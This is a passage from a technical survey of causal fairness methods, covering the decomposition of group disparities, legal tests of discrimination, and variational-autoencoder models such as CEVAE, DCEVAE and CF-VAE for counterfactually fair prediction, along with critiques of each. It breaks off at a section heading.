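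Counterfactual fairness guarantees parity only if everything the predictor uses is independent of $A$. Correlated features violate that assumption, so the dispute over using them remains.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

The size of a gap in admission rates does not determine whether it is fair. In the University of California, Berkeley admissions that Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975, men were 14 percentage points more likely to get in than women. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models that both produce this gap. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, and the rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. In the second, the university ignores the department and favours men by 14 points.

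To separate such cases, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* splits the gap into three parts. Let $\hat{Y}_{1, D_0}$ be the prediction a person would get if $A$ were 1 but their caused features kept the values they would have under $A = 0$. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, they are

$$DE = P(\hat{Y}_{1, D_0} = y \mid A = 0) - P(\hat{Y}_0 = y \mid A = 0)$$
$$IE = P(\hat{Y}_1 = y \mid A = 0) - P(\hat{Y}_{1, D_0} = y \mid A = 0)$$
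$$SE = P(\hat{Y}_1 = y \mid A = 1) - P(\hat{Y}_1 = y \mid A = 0)$$

The direct effect $DE$ changes the attribute for people with $A = 0$ but holds fixed the features it causes. The indirect effect $IE$ then lets those features change too. The spurious effect $SE$ is defined as before, but with everyone's attribute set to 1. When the three effects are added, the middle terms cancel and leave the whole gap. Under the assumptions of the Standard Fairness Model, an analyst can calculate all three from ordinary data, because they are group averages and do not require knowing any individual's counterfactual.

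Plečko and Bareinboim base their rule for what may remain on business necessity, the idea in American employment law that an employer may use a criterion the job requires. Someone, usually a court or regulator, first decides which of the three parts of the gap are necessary. In the predictions, each unnecessary part must be zero, and each necessary part must equal the same part of the gap in actual outcomes. The rule leads to demographic parity if no part is necessary and to calibration if all three are.

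Earlier approaches lacked the second half of the rule and did not limit how large a permitted effect could be. The second half also detects the proxy effect in the birthplace example. There, the predictor $R + U_D + 2p(R)$ has a spurious gap of 1.41, compared with 1 in actual income, so it fails even if a court accepts birthplace as necessary.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* applies the rule to COMPAS, the risk score that the company Northpointe developed. An imaginary court decides that age and sex may count but that race and the features it causes, such as prior offences, may not. These are the parts of the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error between 1.1 and 3.0:

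| Part | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Indirect | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Spurious | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on the direct and indirect parts, which should be zero, but their spurious part is close enough to the actual one to pass. The direct part does not prove that the score uses race, because it includes the effect of any input that the data set does not record. The rule also uses outcomes as recorded, so if the police catch one group's offences more often, a permitted part has to match the biased record.

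Treating all the features that the sensitive attribute doesn't cause as a single group may be too coarse. In a variation on the COMPAS case, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who allows the use of age but not sex, and prior offences but not juvenile ones. The spurious and indirect parts of the disparity then have to be split by feature.

Cutoffs can also turn small differences in scores into large differences in decisions. A bank that lends only to people with a predicted repayment rate of at least 50% refuses someone at 49% and approves someone at 51%. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of necessity to address this. Both require the sensitive attribute to have the same effect on the score as on the outcome. Weak necessity does not allow the cutoff to add to that effect, whereas strong necessity allows it to add any amount.

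Plečko and Bareinboim use the decomposition to argue against relying on parity alone, because a gap of zero can consist of nonzero parts that cancel out. For linear models with coefficients drawn at random, they prove that the most accurate linear predictor without a group gap almost never has all three parts equal to zero. Exact zeros are a strict standard, but three common methods of enforcing parity also left some parts of the gap in the COMPAS data, even though they greatly reduced the total.

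They make a similar complaint about counterfactual fairness, which depends only on the attribute's total effect. Suppose that one sex performs a unit better at work on average, and that the firm pays the other sex a unit more for the same performance. The two effects cancel, so changing a person's sex would not change the distribution of their salary, and salaries look counterfactually fair although the firm pays by sex. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness is a rule for building predictors and was not meant for judging salaries a firm has already set. Anyone who thinks performance should count can choose a version of the requirement that allows predictions to use it.

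### Permitting some caused features

Sex influences which department a student applies to, so department is a caused feature, and Kusner and colleagues' basic requirement would not let a predictor use it directly. Many people nevertheless think a university may admit students by department. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a feature like this a resolving variable, meaning that the attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from $A$ to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. They prove that no test on the data alone can in general detect unresolved discrimination, even for the most accurate possible predictor.

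The definition is sceptical because it treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path except those through a proxy. They define a proxy as a feature that the sensitive attribute causes but that should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. Insurance researchers use the word more broadly for any feature that helps predict the attribute, whether or not the attribute causes it.

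Deleting a proxy is not enough if it has influenced other features. Let $N$ measure how strongly a name suggests a minority group, and suppose that employers' reactions to names affect work experience:

$$D = \alpha A + \beta N + U_D \qquad\qquad \hat{Y} = \lambda_N N + \lambda_D D$$

Setting the name to a fixed value $n$ gives

$$\hat{Y} = (\lambda_N + \lambda_D \beta)\, n + \lambda_D(\alpha A + U_D)$$

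The name has no influence only if $\lambda_N = -\lambda_D \beta$, so the predictor must be a multiple of $D - \beta N$. If having a minority name reduces a candidate's experience by one year, the predictor needs the name as an input to add that year back. The rest of the attribute's influence, $\alpha A$, stays in the prediction.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this method discards all the information in the proxy, including the part unrelated to the attribute. They instead require that a decision be the same as it would have been if the attribute had differed only along the unfair paths, and their method corrects the features those paths affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biased promotion gives men one extra level of seniority, and that each level adds two hours to the working week. Being a man also adds three hours directly,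 which the analyst accepts as fair. For a man at level 5 who works 48 hours, the method uses level 4 and 46 hours, which keeps the three accepted hours. It does not change a woman's record because women are the baseline.

The correction keeps each person's hidden factors fixed, so it needs the same untestable assumption as counterfactual fairness. Silva thinks path-specific versions follow naturally from the original idea but are not easy to implement, and suggests calculating bounds instead of single values.

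Resolving variables, proxies and path-specific fairness all concern directed paths from $A$, so none of them restricts a feature that is only correlated with the attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues note that even in the strictest case, where there are no resolving variables and the attribute may not influence the prediction at all, the two can still be statistically dependent.

| Rule | Features only correlated with $A$ | Features that $A$ causes |
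|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Allowed | Allowed once the influence of $A$ is removed |
| Demographic parity | Allowed if predictions are distributed equally across groups | Same condition |
| Resolving variables | Allowed | Allowed if resolving |
| Proxies | Allowed | Allowed unless a proxy influences the prediction |
| Path-specific fairness | Allowed | Allowed after correcting for unfair paths |
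| Business necessity | Allowed if necessary, up to the effect in actual outcomes | Same condition |

The last four rules require someone to decide which influences are acceptable. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which reprints the work by Kilbertus and colleagues, calls these decisions "deliberate judgment calls".

### Removing only the disallowed influence

Recent methods try to remove a sensitive attribute's disallowed influence on predictions while keeping the influence people have decided to allow. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, do this for continuous attributes such as age, where comparing every pair of values would be impractical. They measure influence along a path by multiplying the derivatives of its steps. Along a disallowed path, the product must be zero for everyone. Along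 an allowed path, each step must have the same derivative in the predictor as in the process that generated the data.

Suppose reoffending risk is $3 \times \text{priors} - 0.1 \times \text{age}$, where priors are earlier offences, and older defendants have more of them. The court allows priors but not the direct effect of age. A model fitted without age would give priors a weight below 3, because having more priors would also be a sign that a person is older and therefore less likely to reoffend. The fair predictor keeps the weight of 3 and gives age a weight of zero.

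Edström and colleagues derive the condition under which a predictor can meet both requirements. When no predictor can, their algorithm lets the user trade one requirement against the other. In their experiments on simulated and real data, it outperformed earlier methods when the comparison counted whether allowed influences survived, which they designed it to preserve. They prove that removing influence along every path makes the direct and indirect effects zero. The proof does not cover the spurious effect, so the method keeps correlated features by default.

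Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, alter the training data so that the attribute affects the outcome only through features the analyst has named as admissible. In their example, an employer hires men for manual work more often than women of the same strength, and strength is admissible. Some earlier methods remove this disparity by changing the strength data until all women are weak and all men are strong. CausalPre keeps the realistic spread of strength and corrects the hiring decisions. It does not require a causal graph from the user, but it assumes that the independences in the data match those implied by the true graph.

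Checking a finished model requires the same declarations about the causal graph and its allowed paths. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose measuring the share of decisions that switch when $A$ changes along disallowed paths only. They simulated 10,000 credit applicants. When gender affected approval only through allowed features, the measure was zero, although the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. With direct discrimination, it was 0.43, but it fell to 0.012 when they left the discriminatory arrow out of the graph. An institution that omitted that arrow would therefore pass the check.

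### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All of these rules assume that the attribute is separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They compare sex to religion, arguing that being religious consists of having certain beliefs and practices and so does not cause them. Similarly, they argue, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex is as a social category.

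They challenge modularity, the assumption that one can change a single mechanism in a causal model and leave the others as they are. Drawing an arrow from sex to department choice assumes that sex exists separately from such choices. If it does not, asking what a woman would have chosen as a man, with all else about her unchanged, has no clear meaning. According to Rosenblatt and Witter, Kasirzadeh and Smart make a related argument that counterfactual fairness may need an "incoherent theory" of social categories.

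Silva thinks one version of the objection keeps coming back despite being mistaken. Even if no intervention could change every aspect of race at once, it does not follow that no aspect of race can cause anything. Kusner and colleagues suggest intervening on something narrower, as do Kilbertus and colleagues, who propose a proxy such as a person's name.

The reply about proxies works, but it answers a narrower question, because the effect of a name is only part of what people mean by racial discrimination. Silva's reply deals with the difficulty of intervening but not with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim about what sex is. If they are right, the problem is mainly with the features treated as effects of the sensitive attribute. Subtracting the effect of sex from occupation to find a hidden factor makes little sense if occupation is part of what sex is. Age is not part of sex, so a predictor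 that uses only age avoids the problem. Zip code is less safe, because if living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it is to belong to a race in a given society, zip code is not merely correlated with race, whichever way the arrows in the causal graph point.

### The legal tests

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people worse because of race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the causal test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct effect.

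Using a correlated feature is not disparate treatment in itself. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an employer who acts on years of service does not necessarily act on age, though the two are usually correlated. The Court left open the possibility that an employer who uses pension status as a stand-in for age does discriminate. A trained model can use birthplace as a stand-in for race without anyone intending it, which makes it hard to apply a test that depends on the employer's motive.

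Under Title VII, as amended in 1991, a practice that causes a disparate impact is unlawful even without discriminatory intent, unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in housing but required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give these rules low enforcement priority, but it could not change the statutes. The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits neutral criteria that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they have an objective justification.

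In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must show that a practice causes a gap between groups, but does not have to show that race causes the feature the practice relies on. A lender's zip code rule can therefore be unlawful whether race causes applicants' zip codes or is only correlated with them.

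## Learning separate hidden factors for the two groups of features

Once an institution has decided which influences of the sensitive attribute to allow, it still needs to know each person's hidden factors. In the income model, the equation is known, so subtraction gives $U_D = D - 2A$. Real records have dozens of columns, many of them categories such as occupation, and nobody knows the equations that produced them. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks, most often variational autoencoders (VAEs), to learn the equations and the hidden factors together.

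### How a VAE infers hidden factors

A VAE has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a person's record $x$ and outputs a mean and a variance for each hidden variable $u$. These define a normal distribution $q(u \mid x)$ over the values of $u$ that could have produced the record. The decoder takes a value of $u$ and outputs a distribution $p(x \mid u)$ over records. The model also has a prior $p(u)$, the distribution of $u$ before any record is known, which is usually normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

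Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded data. That requires averaging over every possible $u$, which takes too long, so training maximises a quantity that is never larger:

$$\log p(x) \ge E_{q(u \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid u)] - KL(q(u \mid x)\,\|\,p(u))$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the record from hidden values drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal prior, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For one hidden variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, so a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 make this term lower the bound by 2. The two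 sides of the inequality differ by another KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of $u$ given $x$.

Computing counterfactuals requires a decoder that also takes $A$ as an input. The encoder infers the hidden values (abduction), $A$ is replaced with a new value (action), and the decoder runs on the same hidden values with the new $A$ (prediction).

### CEVAE, in which the attribute leaks into the hidden factor

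Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, introduced the Causal Effect VAE (CEVAE) to estimate the effects of medical treatments. A patient's socio-economic status may influence both which medicine they get and how healthy they are. No record contains it directly, but income and address reflect it. CEVAE has one hidden variable $u$ (a list of 20 numbers by default), with arrows from $u$ to the treatment, the features and the outcome, and an arrow from the treatment to the outcome. With $A$ in place of the treatment, training maximises

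$$E_{q(u \mid A, x, Y)}[\log p(x, A \mid u) + \log p(Y \mid A, u)] - KL(q(u \mid A, x, Y)\,\|\,p(u)) + \log q(A \mid x) + \log q(Y \mid x, A)$$

The last two terms train extra networks that predict the treatment and the outcome of new patients, because the encoder needs both as inputs.

The graph has no arrow from the treatment to the features. This makes sense in medicine, where income and address come before the prescription, but much less when $A$ is sex and the features include occupation. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, point out that the effect of $A$ on the features then ends up in $u$. Men and women have different occupations, and the model can reproduce this only if $u$ differs between them. Changing $A$ doesn't change $u$, so a person's occupation stays the same in the counterfactual.

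Kim and colleagues show this fault with photographs of faces, where the attribute is whether a person smiles. Smiling makes people open their mouths and narrow their eyes, but the mouth stayed closed when CEVAE added a smile to a face.

CEVAE also uses a separate network to predict the outcome for each value of $A$. The network for $A = 1$ is trained only on people with $A = 1$. For a counterfactual, it receives hidden values from people with $A = 0$, and its training data may contain few similar values. Few women in the photographs have a moustache, and when Kim and colleagues used CEVAE to add one, the images were blurred.

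### mCEVAE, which also erases what is only correlated

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, changed the graph. They wanted to predict long hospital stays and deaths among 129,633 patients of Stanford's hospitals, using 368,117 yes/no features, with race, sex or age as the sensitive attribute. In their model, which Kim and colleagues call mCEVAE, both $A$ and $u$ have arrows to all the features and to the outcome. Training minimises

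$$-E_{q(u \mid A, x)}[\lambda_x \log p(x \mid u, A) + \lambda_Y \log p(Y \mid u, A)] + \lambda_1 MMD(q(u), p(u)) + \lambda_2 \sum_k MMD(q(u \mid A = a_k), p(u))$$

where each $\lambda$ is a weight that the researchers choose. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that compares how similar values are within each one with how similar they are across the two. The $\lambda_1$ term compares the hidden values of all patients with the prior. Pfohl and colleagues use it instead of the KL term because ordinary VAE training can end with a decoder that ignores $u$, so that $u$ contains no information about the patient. The $\lambda_2$ term makes the same comparison within each group. If every group's hidden values follow the same prior, $u$ is independent of $A$.

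This stops the leak, but the model has to attribute every difference between the groups to $A$. Because $u$ has the same distribution in both groups, changing $A$ for everyone changes the average outcome by the whole gap between the groups, whatever caused it. When Pfohl and colleagues studied one demographic attribute, they kept the others as features, so with race as $A$, their model treats a patient's age as an effect of race.

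The birthplace example shows both faults in numbers. There, $D = 2A + U_D$ and $Y = R + D + U_Y$, and the birthplace score $R$ is one point higher on average in the favoured group, although race does not cause it. The person with $A = 1$, $R = 1.5$ and $D = 2.5$ has a forecast income of 4. These are the values that each model gives the same person under $A = 0$, provided it fits the data well:

| | Birthplace score | Job score | Forecast income |
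|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| CEVAE | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| mCEVAE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

CEVAE can fit the data by storing $R$ and $D$ in $u$, and changing $A$ then has no effect. mCEVAE writes the birthplace score as $A$ plus an independent remainder, so changing a person's race moves their birthplace to a poorer area. The remainder is $R - A$, which the predictor with demographic parity also computes. When Kim and colleagues used mCEVAE to add a smile, it also changed features that smiling does not cause, such as hair colour.

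Pfohl and colleagues relaxed counterfactual fairness to require the same prediction for a patient and their counterfactual only if the two have the same outcome. They reasoned that a patient whose risk would have been different should get a different prediction. After training the VAE, they fit a predictor with a loss that combines its error on the real patient, its error on the counterfactual patient, and, when the outcomes agree, the squared difference between the two predictions on the log-odds scale.

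mCEVAE's approach is still in use. Generali Lince and colleagues included a VAE of this kind in their 2026 robustness tests, with a single number as the hidden variable and an MMD penalty that makes it independent of $A$. It does no harm when the attribute really is independent of every feature it does not cause. In the Adult and COMPAS data, it isn't.

### DCEVAE's encoders and decoders

Kim and colleagues assume the features are already sorted into the two lists and build the Disentangled Causal Effect VAE (DCEVAE), a model with a hidden factor for each list. Their example is a woman who went to a women-only school. Had she been a man, she would have gone to a different school but been born in the same year. To represent this, a model needs one hidden factor behind schooling that is independent of sex, and another behind year of birth that may be correlated with sex.

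DCEVAE has two encoders, each of which outputs the means and variances of a normal distribution:

- $q(U_D \mid A, D, Y)$ infers the hidden factor behind the caused features.
- $q(U_R \mid A, R, Y)$ infers the hidden factor behind the non-caused features.

It has three decoders:

- $p(D \mid A, U_D)$ rebuilds the caused features, with $A$ as an input.
- $p(R \mid U_R)$ rebuilds the non-caused features, without $A$.
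- $p(Y \mid A, U_D, U_R)$ gives the probability of the outcome.

To produce a counterfactual, the encoders infer $U_D$ and $U_R$ from the real record, and the decoders for $D$ and $Y$ run again with the other value of $A$. The features that $A$ does not cause keep their recorded values.

The decoder for the outcome takes the hidden factors as inputs, not the features. In the income model, where $Y = 5D + 0.5R + U_Y$ and $D = 2A + U_D$, the decoder would learn $10A + 5U_D + 0.5U_R$. The weight of 10 is the total effect of sex. Most or all of that effect may run through occupation in one data set and none of it in another. DCEVAE therefore cannot separate direct from indirect effects, and an institution that accepts an effect through occupation but not direct discrimination would need a different model.

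Corrected for one sign error, the lower bound is

$$\log p(D, R, Y \mid A) \ge E[\log p(Y \mid A, U_D, U_R)] + E[\log p(D \mid A, U_D)] + E[\log p(R \mid U_R)]$$
$$-\; KL(q(U_D \mid A, D, Y)\,\|\,p(U_D)) - KL(q(U_R \mid A, R, Y)\,\|\,p(U_R))$$

The three terms on the first line reward accurate reconstruction of the outcome, the caused features and the non-caused features. The KL terms keep each person's hidden factors close to the prior.

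Both the preprint and the published version of the paper add the KL terms instead of subtracting them. The sum is then no longer a lower bound, and maximising it would push the hidden factors as far as possible from the prior. Training would never converge, because the KL divergence has no upper limit. Since the model did train, the error is probably in the formula and not in the code. The paper's version of the mCEVAE objective has the same error, as it adds the MMD penalties to a quantity that training should maximise.

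### Keeping the attribute out of $U_D$

Nothing in the bound prevents $U_D$ from containing information about $A$. The encoder could store the job score itself in $U_D$, and changing $A$ would then have too little effect, as in CEVAE. Kim and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

$$L_{TC} = E\left[\log \frac{q(U_D \mid A, U_R)}{q(U_D)}\right]$$

This penalty is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the three variables and the distribution they would have if $U_D$ were independent of the pair $(A, U_R)$. It is zero only when that independence holds. $A$ and $U_R$ have the same joint distribution in both cases, so the penalty allows any amount of correlation between them. Allowing this correlation is the main point of the design, and mCEVAE's penalty discourages it.

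Calculating the penalty directly would mean adding up the encoder's distributions for everyone in the data. Kim and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a technique from an earlier model called FactorVAE. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of people and infer $U_D$ and $U_R$ for each. Their real triples $(A, U_R, U_D)$ are samples from the joint distribution.
2. Shuffle the values of $U_D$ among the people, keeping each person's $A$ and $U_R$ together. In the shuffled triples, $U_D$ is unrelated to the other two.
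3. Train a third network, the discriminator $C$, to output the probability that a triple is real and not shuffled.
4. Estimate the penalty as the average of $\log \frac{C}{1 - C}$ over the real triples.

The last step works because, for the best possible discriminator, $C/(1 - C)$ is the ratio of the two probability densities, and the average log of that ratio is the KL divergence. An output of 0.8 means the triple is four times as likely among the real triples as among the shuffled ones, and it contributes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to the average. An output of 0.5 contributes nothing. If $U_D$ held the job score itself, high values would occur more often with $A = 1$ in the real triples but not in the shuffled ones, so the discriminator could tell the two kinds of triple apart.

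Training alternates between improving the discriminator with the encoders fixed and updating the encoders and decoders with the discriminator fixed. The second phase minimises $\beta_{TC} L_{TC}$ minus the lower bound, where $\beta_{TC}$ is a weight.

For a simplified version with linear networks, Kim and colleagues prove that as this weight grows, the covariance matrix of the hidden factors splits into two blocks, one for $U_D$ and one for $U_R$. They also show the blocks in a trained model with five numbers in each factor and a weight of 1,000. The blocks confirm that the penalty separates the two factors from each other, but not that each is the true factor behind its features.

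### The prior for $U_R$

Kim and colleagues allow $U_R$ to be correlated with $A$, but they give it the same prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, in both groups. If $U_R$ has the same distribution whatever $A$ is, and the decoder for $R$ does not use $A$, then the model makes the non-caused features independent of $A$, even though it was designed to preserve their correlation.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. For a real person, the encoder takes the recorded birthplace score as input, and the decoder can rebuild that score only if $U_R$ contains it, including the part that differs between the groups. The reconstruction term therefore preserves the correlation, while the KL term weakens it by pulling everyone's $U_R$ towards zero. Almost all of the correlation remains when the non-caused features are easy to rebuild, but when they are noisy, the pull is stronger and the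 two groups end up closer together than they are in the data.

In the birthplace example, sharing one prior lowers the average log-probability of the data by about 0.11 per person compared with a separate prior for each group. This loss is small, and the shared prior is a fairly minor flaw when the model is used for counterfactuals of real people. It is a more serious flaw when the model is used to generate synthetic people. Drawing $U_R$ from the prior and assigning race at random gives both groups the same average birthplace score, so the synthetic data loses the correlation between race and birthplace. A prior $p(U_R \mid A)$ with its own mean and variance in each group would fix this without otherwise changing the lower bound.

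The missing link between the two groups of features is a bigger problem. The Standard Fairness Model has an arrow from $R$ to $D$, since age, for example, influences a person's occupation and working hours. DCEVAE has no such arrow, because its decoder for $D$ takes only $A$ and $U_D$, and its penalty keeps $U_D$ independent of $U_R$. Suppose that people from prosperous places also get better jobs, so that $D = 2A + 0.5R + U_D$. The average job score then differs by 2.5 between the groups, with 2 due to race and 0.5 to birthplace. Since $U_D$ is independent of $A$, the decoder has to attribute all 2.5 to $A$. DCEVAE therefore counts the effect of birthplace as an effect of race, as mCEVAE does, but only for the caused features.

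Giving the decoder for $D$ the non-caused features as an extra input would fix this. *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (2021) presents a model that infers a sensitive attribute the data does not record. The paper sorts the columns of the Adult data the same way as Kim and colleagues, but in its causal graph, race, age and native country influence the caused features along with sex.

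### The fairness penalty and the final classifier

So far the model describes the data, unfairness included. To make it fair, Kim and colleagues add a second penalty, with a weight $\beta_f$:

$$L_f = E\big[\,\| p(Y \mid A, U_D, U_R) - p(Y \mid \neg A, U_D, U_R) \|_2\,\big]$$

Here $\neg A$ is the other value of the attribute. The penalty is the average distance between the outcome probabilities that the decoder gives for a person under the two values. The complete loss is

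$$L = -\,\text{lower bound} + \beta_{TC} L_{TC} + \beta_f L_f$$

With a large $\beta_f$, the outcome decoder uses only $U_D$ and $U_R$, not $A$. This satisfies counterfactual fairness if the hidden factors are correct. But the decoder can still use $U_R$ as a proxy for $A$, so in the birthplace example it would learn $R + U_D + 2p(R)$.

Kim and colleagues make the final predictions with an ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression, rather than with this decoder. The decoder's inputs come from encoders that take the outcome as an input, and the outcome is unknown for a new person. They train the classifier on a new data set generated by the decoders, in which each person appears twice, once with their own value of $A$ and once with the other, each time with rebuilt features and a predicted outcome. To score a new person, the classifier uses the raw features and $A$, with no hidden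 factors.

This makes the method easy to use, but the fairness of the result also depends on the classifier. In the birthplace example, the two versions of a person have job scores that differ by 2 and nearly the same outcome. A linear model can reproduce this by giving $D$ a weight of 1 and $A$ a weight of −2, which is why the classifier needs $A$ as an input. Generali Lince and colleagues generated data in which the effect of $A$ on a feature differs from person to person, so a single weight for $A$ cannot cancel it. A classifier that is too simple can then be unfair even if the VAE has learned everything correctly.

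### DCFDG, for data that drift over time

Lin and colleagues extend DCEVAE to data that change from one period to the next. Their model, Disentanglement for Counterfactual Fairness-aware Domain Generalization (DCFDG), has four hidden variables. The distributions of $U_D$ and $U_R$ stay the same in every period. The other two variables, written here as $V_D$ and $V_R$, describe what is specific to period $t$ in the caused and non-caused features, respectively.

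The period variables have a prior that depends on the past. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, takes their values in earlier periods and outputs the mean and variance for the next one. For each period, the lower bound contains the reconstruction terms

$$E[\log p(D^t \mid U_D, V_D^t, A)] + E[\log p(R^t \mid U_R, V_R^t)] + E[\log p(Y^t \mid U_D, U_R, A)]$$

minus a KL term for each of the four hidden variables. Lin and colleagues subtract these terms, as a lower bound requires. Their loss adds the same two penalties as DCEVAE, for fairness and for the independence of $U_D$ from $A$ and $U_R$, again with a discriminator.

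None of the four encoders takes the outcome as an input, so Lin and colleagues can infer $U_D$ and $U_R$ for a new person and pass them, together with $A$, to the classifier they trained within the model. They don't need a second classifier, so the fairness penalty applies to the predictor they use. However, $U_R$ still has one prior for both groups, and the decoder for $D$ still takes no input from the non-caused features.

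The classifier does not receive $V_D$ or $V_R$, because information specific to one period may mislead in the next. Leaving them out helps if the drift is irrelevant to the outcome. For the Adult data, Lin and colleagues create 18 artificial periods by ordering people from youngest to oldest, so the period reflects age. Age predicts income, and the sorting of features permits its use as a non-caused feature, but the design pushes it into a variable that the classifier never receives. The model also assumes that $U_D$ and $U_R$ relate to the outcome in the same way in every period, so it does not cover changes such as a shift in how much employers pay for a given skill.

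### CF-VAE, which also considers relevance to the outcome

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness*, sort features into four groups by whether the sensitive attribute $A$ causes them and whether they cause the outcome. To avoid discarding the features that $A$ causes, they propose the Counterfactual Fairness VAE (CF-VAE), which extracts a fair summary of all the features.

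The four groups appear in the proof that the summary is fair, but not in the trained model. CF-VAE has one encoder that turns $A$ into a code $Z_A$ and another that turns all the other features together into a code $Z_X$. It adds knowledge of a different kind, a small causal graph of concepts, such as an arrow from intelligence to career. Experts are more likely to agree on a graph of three concepts than on one of 14 columns. If the matrix $C$ holds the strengths of the arrows, the structured code is

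$$Z_X' = (I - C^T)^{-1} Z_X$$

For the Adult data, Xu and colleagues use three concepts. Arrows of strength 1 run from the first to the second and third, and from the second to the third. Under the formula, the third concept is $2Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3$, because the first influences it both directly and through the second. The paper gives $Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3$, which omits the first concept's influence through the second.

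Training minimises the negative of a lower bound, with reconstruction and KL terms for both codes, plus two penalties. The first is the total correlation of $Z_X$, with a weight of 10, which makes the components of $Z_X$ independent before the graph connects them. The second is the average cosine similarity between $Z_A$ and the structured code $Z_X'$, which is meant to keep information about $A$ out of $Z_X'$.

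The cosine penalty is a weak safeguard. It measures the angle between a person's two codes, and two codes can be at right angles for everyone while one determines the other. If $Z_A = (z, 0)$ and $Z_X' = (0, z)$, the similarity is always zero, yet anyone who knows $Z_X'$ knows $Z_A$. As printed, the penalty is also lowest at a similarity of −1, not at zero. The penalty's weakness matters because the decoder that rebuilds the features, unlike the one in DCEVAE, does not take $A$ as an input. Rebuilding a person's occupation accurately therefore requires a code that includes the effect of sex, so the reconstruction term works against fairness. The proof avoids this problem by assuming perfect learning, in which the code is a cause of the features and has no link to $A$.

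CF-VAE also does not model features that are only correlated with the sensitive attribute. In the Adult experiment, Xu and colleagues treat race, age, sex and native country as sensitive. These four attributes include every feature that Kim and colleagues classed as non-caused, and they plausibly influence the remaining columns.

### EXOC, which models hidden causes of the attribute

All these models treat the attribute as given, though it may have causes. In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention the link between race and where populations live. Their framework, EXOC (from "exogenous"), replaces the direct arrow from the sensitive attribute $A$ to the outcome $Y$ with a hidden variable $A'$ that causes both. A second hidden variable, $K$, represents a person's knowledge or ability and influences the observed features and the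 outcome.

The model learns the hidden variables by minimising a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{ELBO} + \gamma \cdot \mathcal{R}\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \| A'_i - A''_i \|_2^2\right)$$

$L_{ELBO}$ is the negative of the lower bound, $N$ is the number of people, and $\mathcal{R}$ rescales the second part so that both parts start at a similar size. The control node $A''$ is another hidden variable, which the model derives from the outcome. Tian and colleagues argue that tying $A'$ to $A''$ weakens the flow of information from the attribute to the outcome, so that a larger $\gamma$ improves fairness but lowers accuracy. When they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 2, fairness improved and accuracy mostly fell, and they chose 1.2. The final predictor is a regression on $K$, so $A'$ seems to help by capturing associations between race and the outcome that $K$ would otherwise capture.

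Their theoretical case is weak. For a linear model, they compare how much the outcome changes when $A$ changes, with and without $A'$, and conclude that $A'$ helps because the direct effect of $A$ is larger than the random variation. But their version has no direct effect only because they deleted the arrow from $A$ to the outcome. If employers pay people differently because of race, the difference remains in the data after the arrow from race to income is deleted, and the model will attribute it to a shared cause.

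A predictor that used $A'$ itself would also raise the problem of the mother's race, because the non-descendant lemma allows a predictor to use a cause of the attribute.

### CAD-VAE, which learns a shared code without a sorted list

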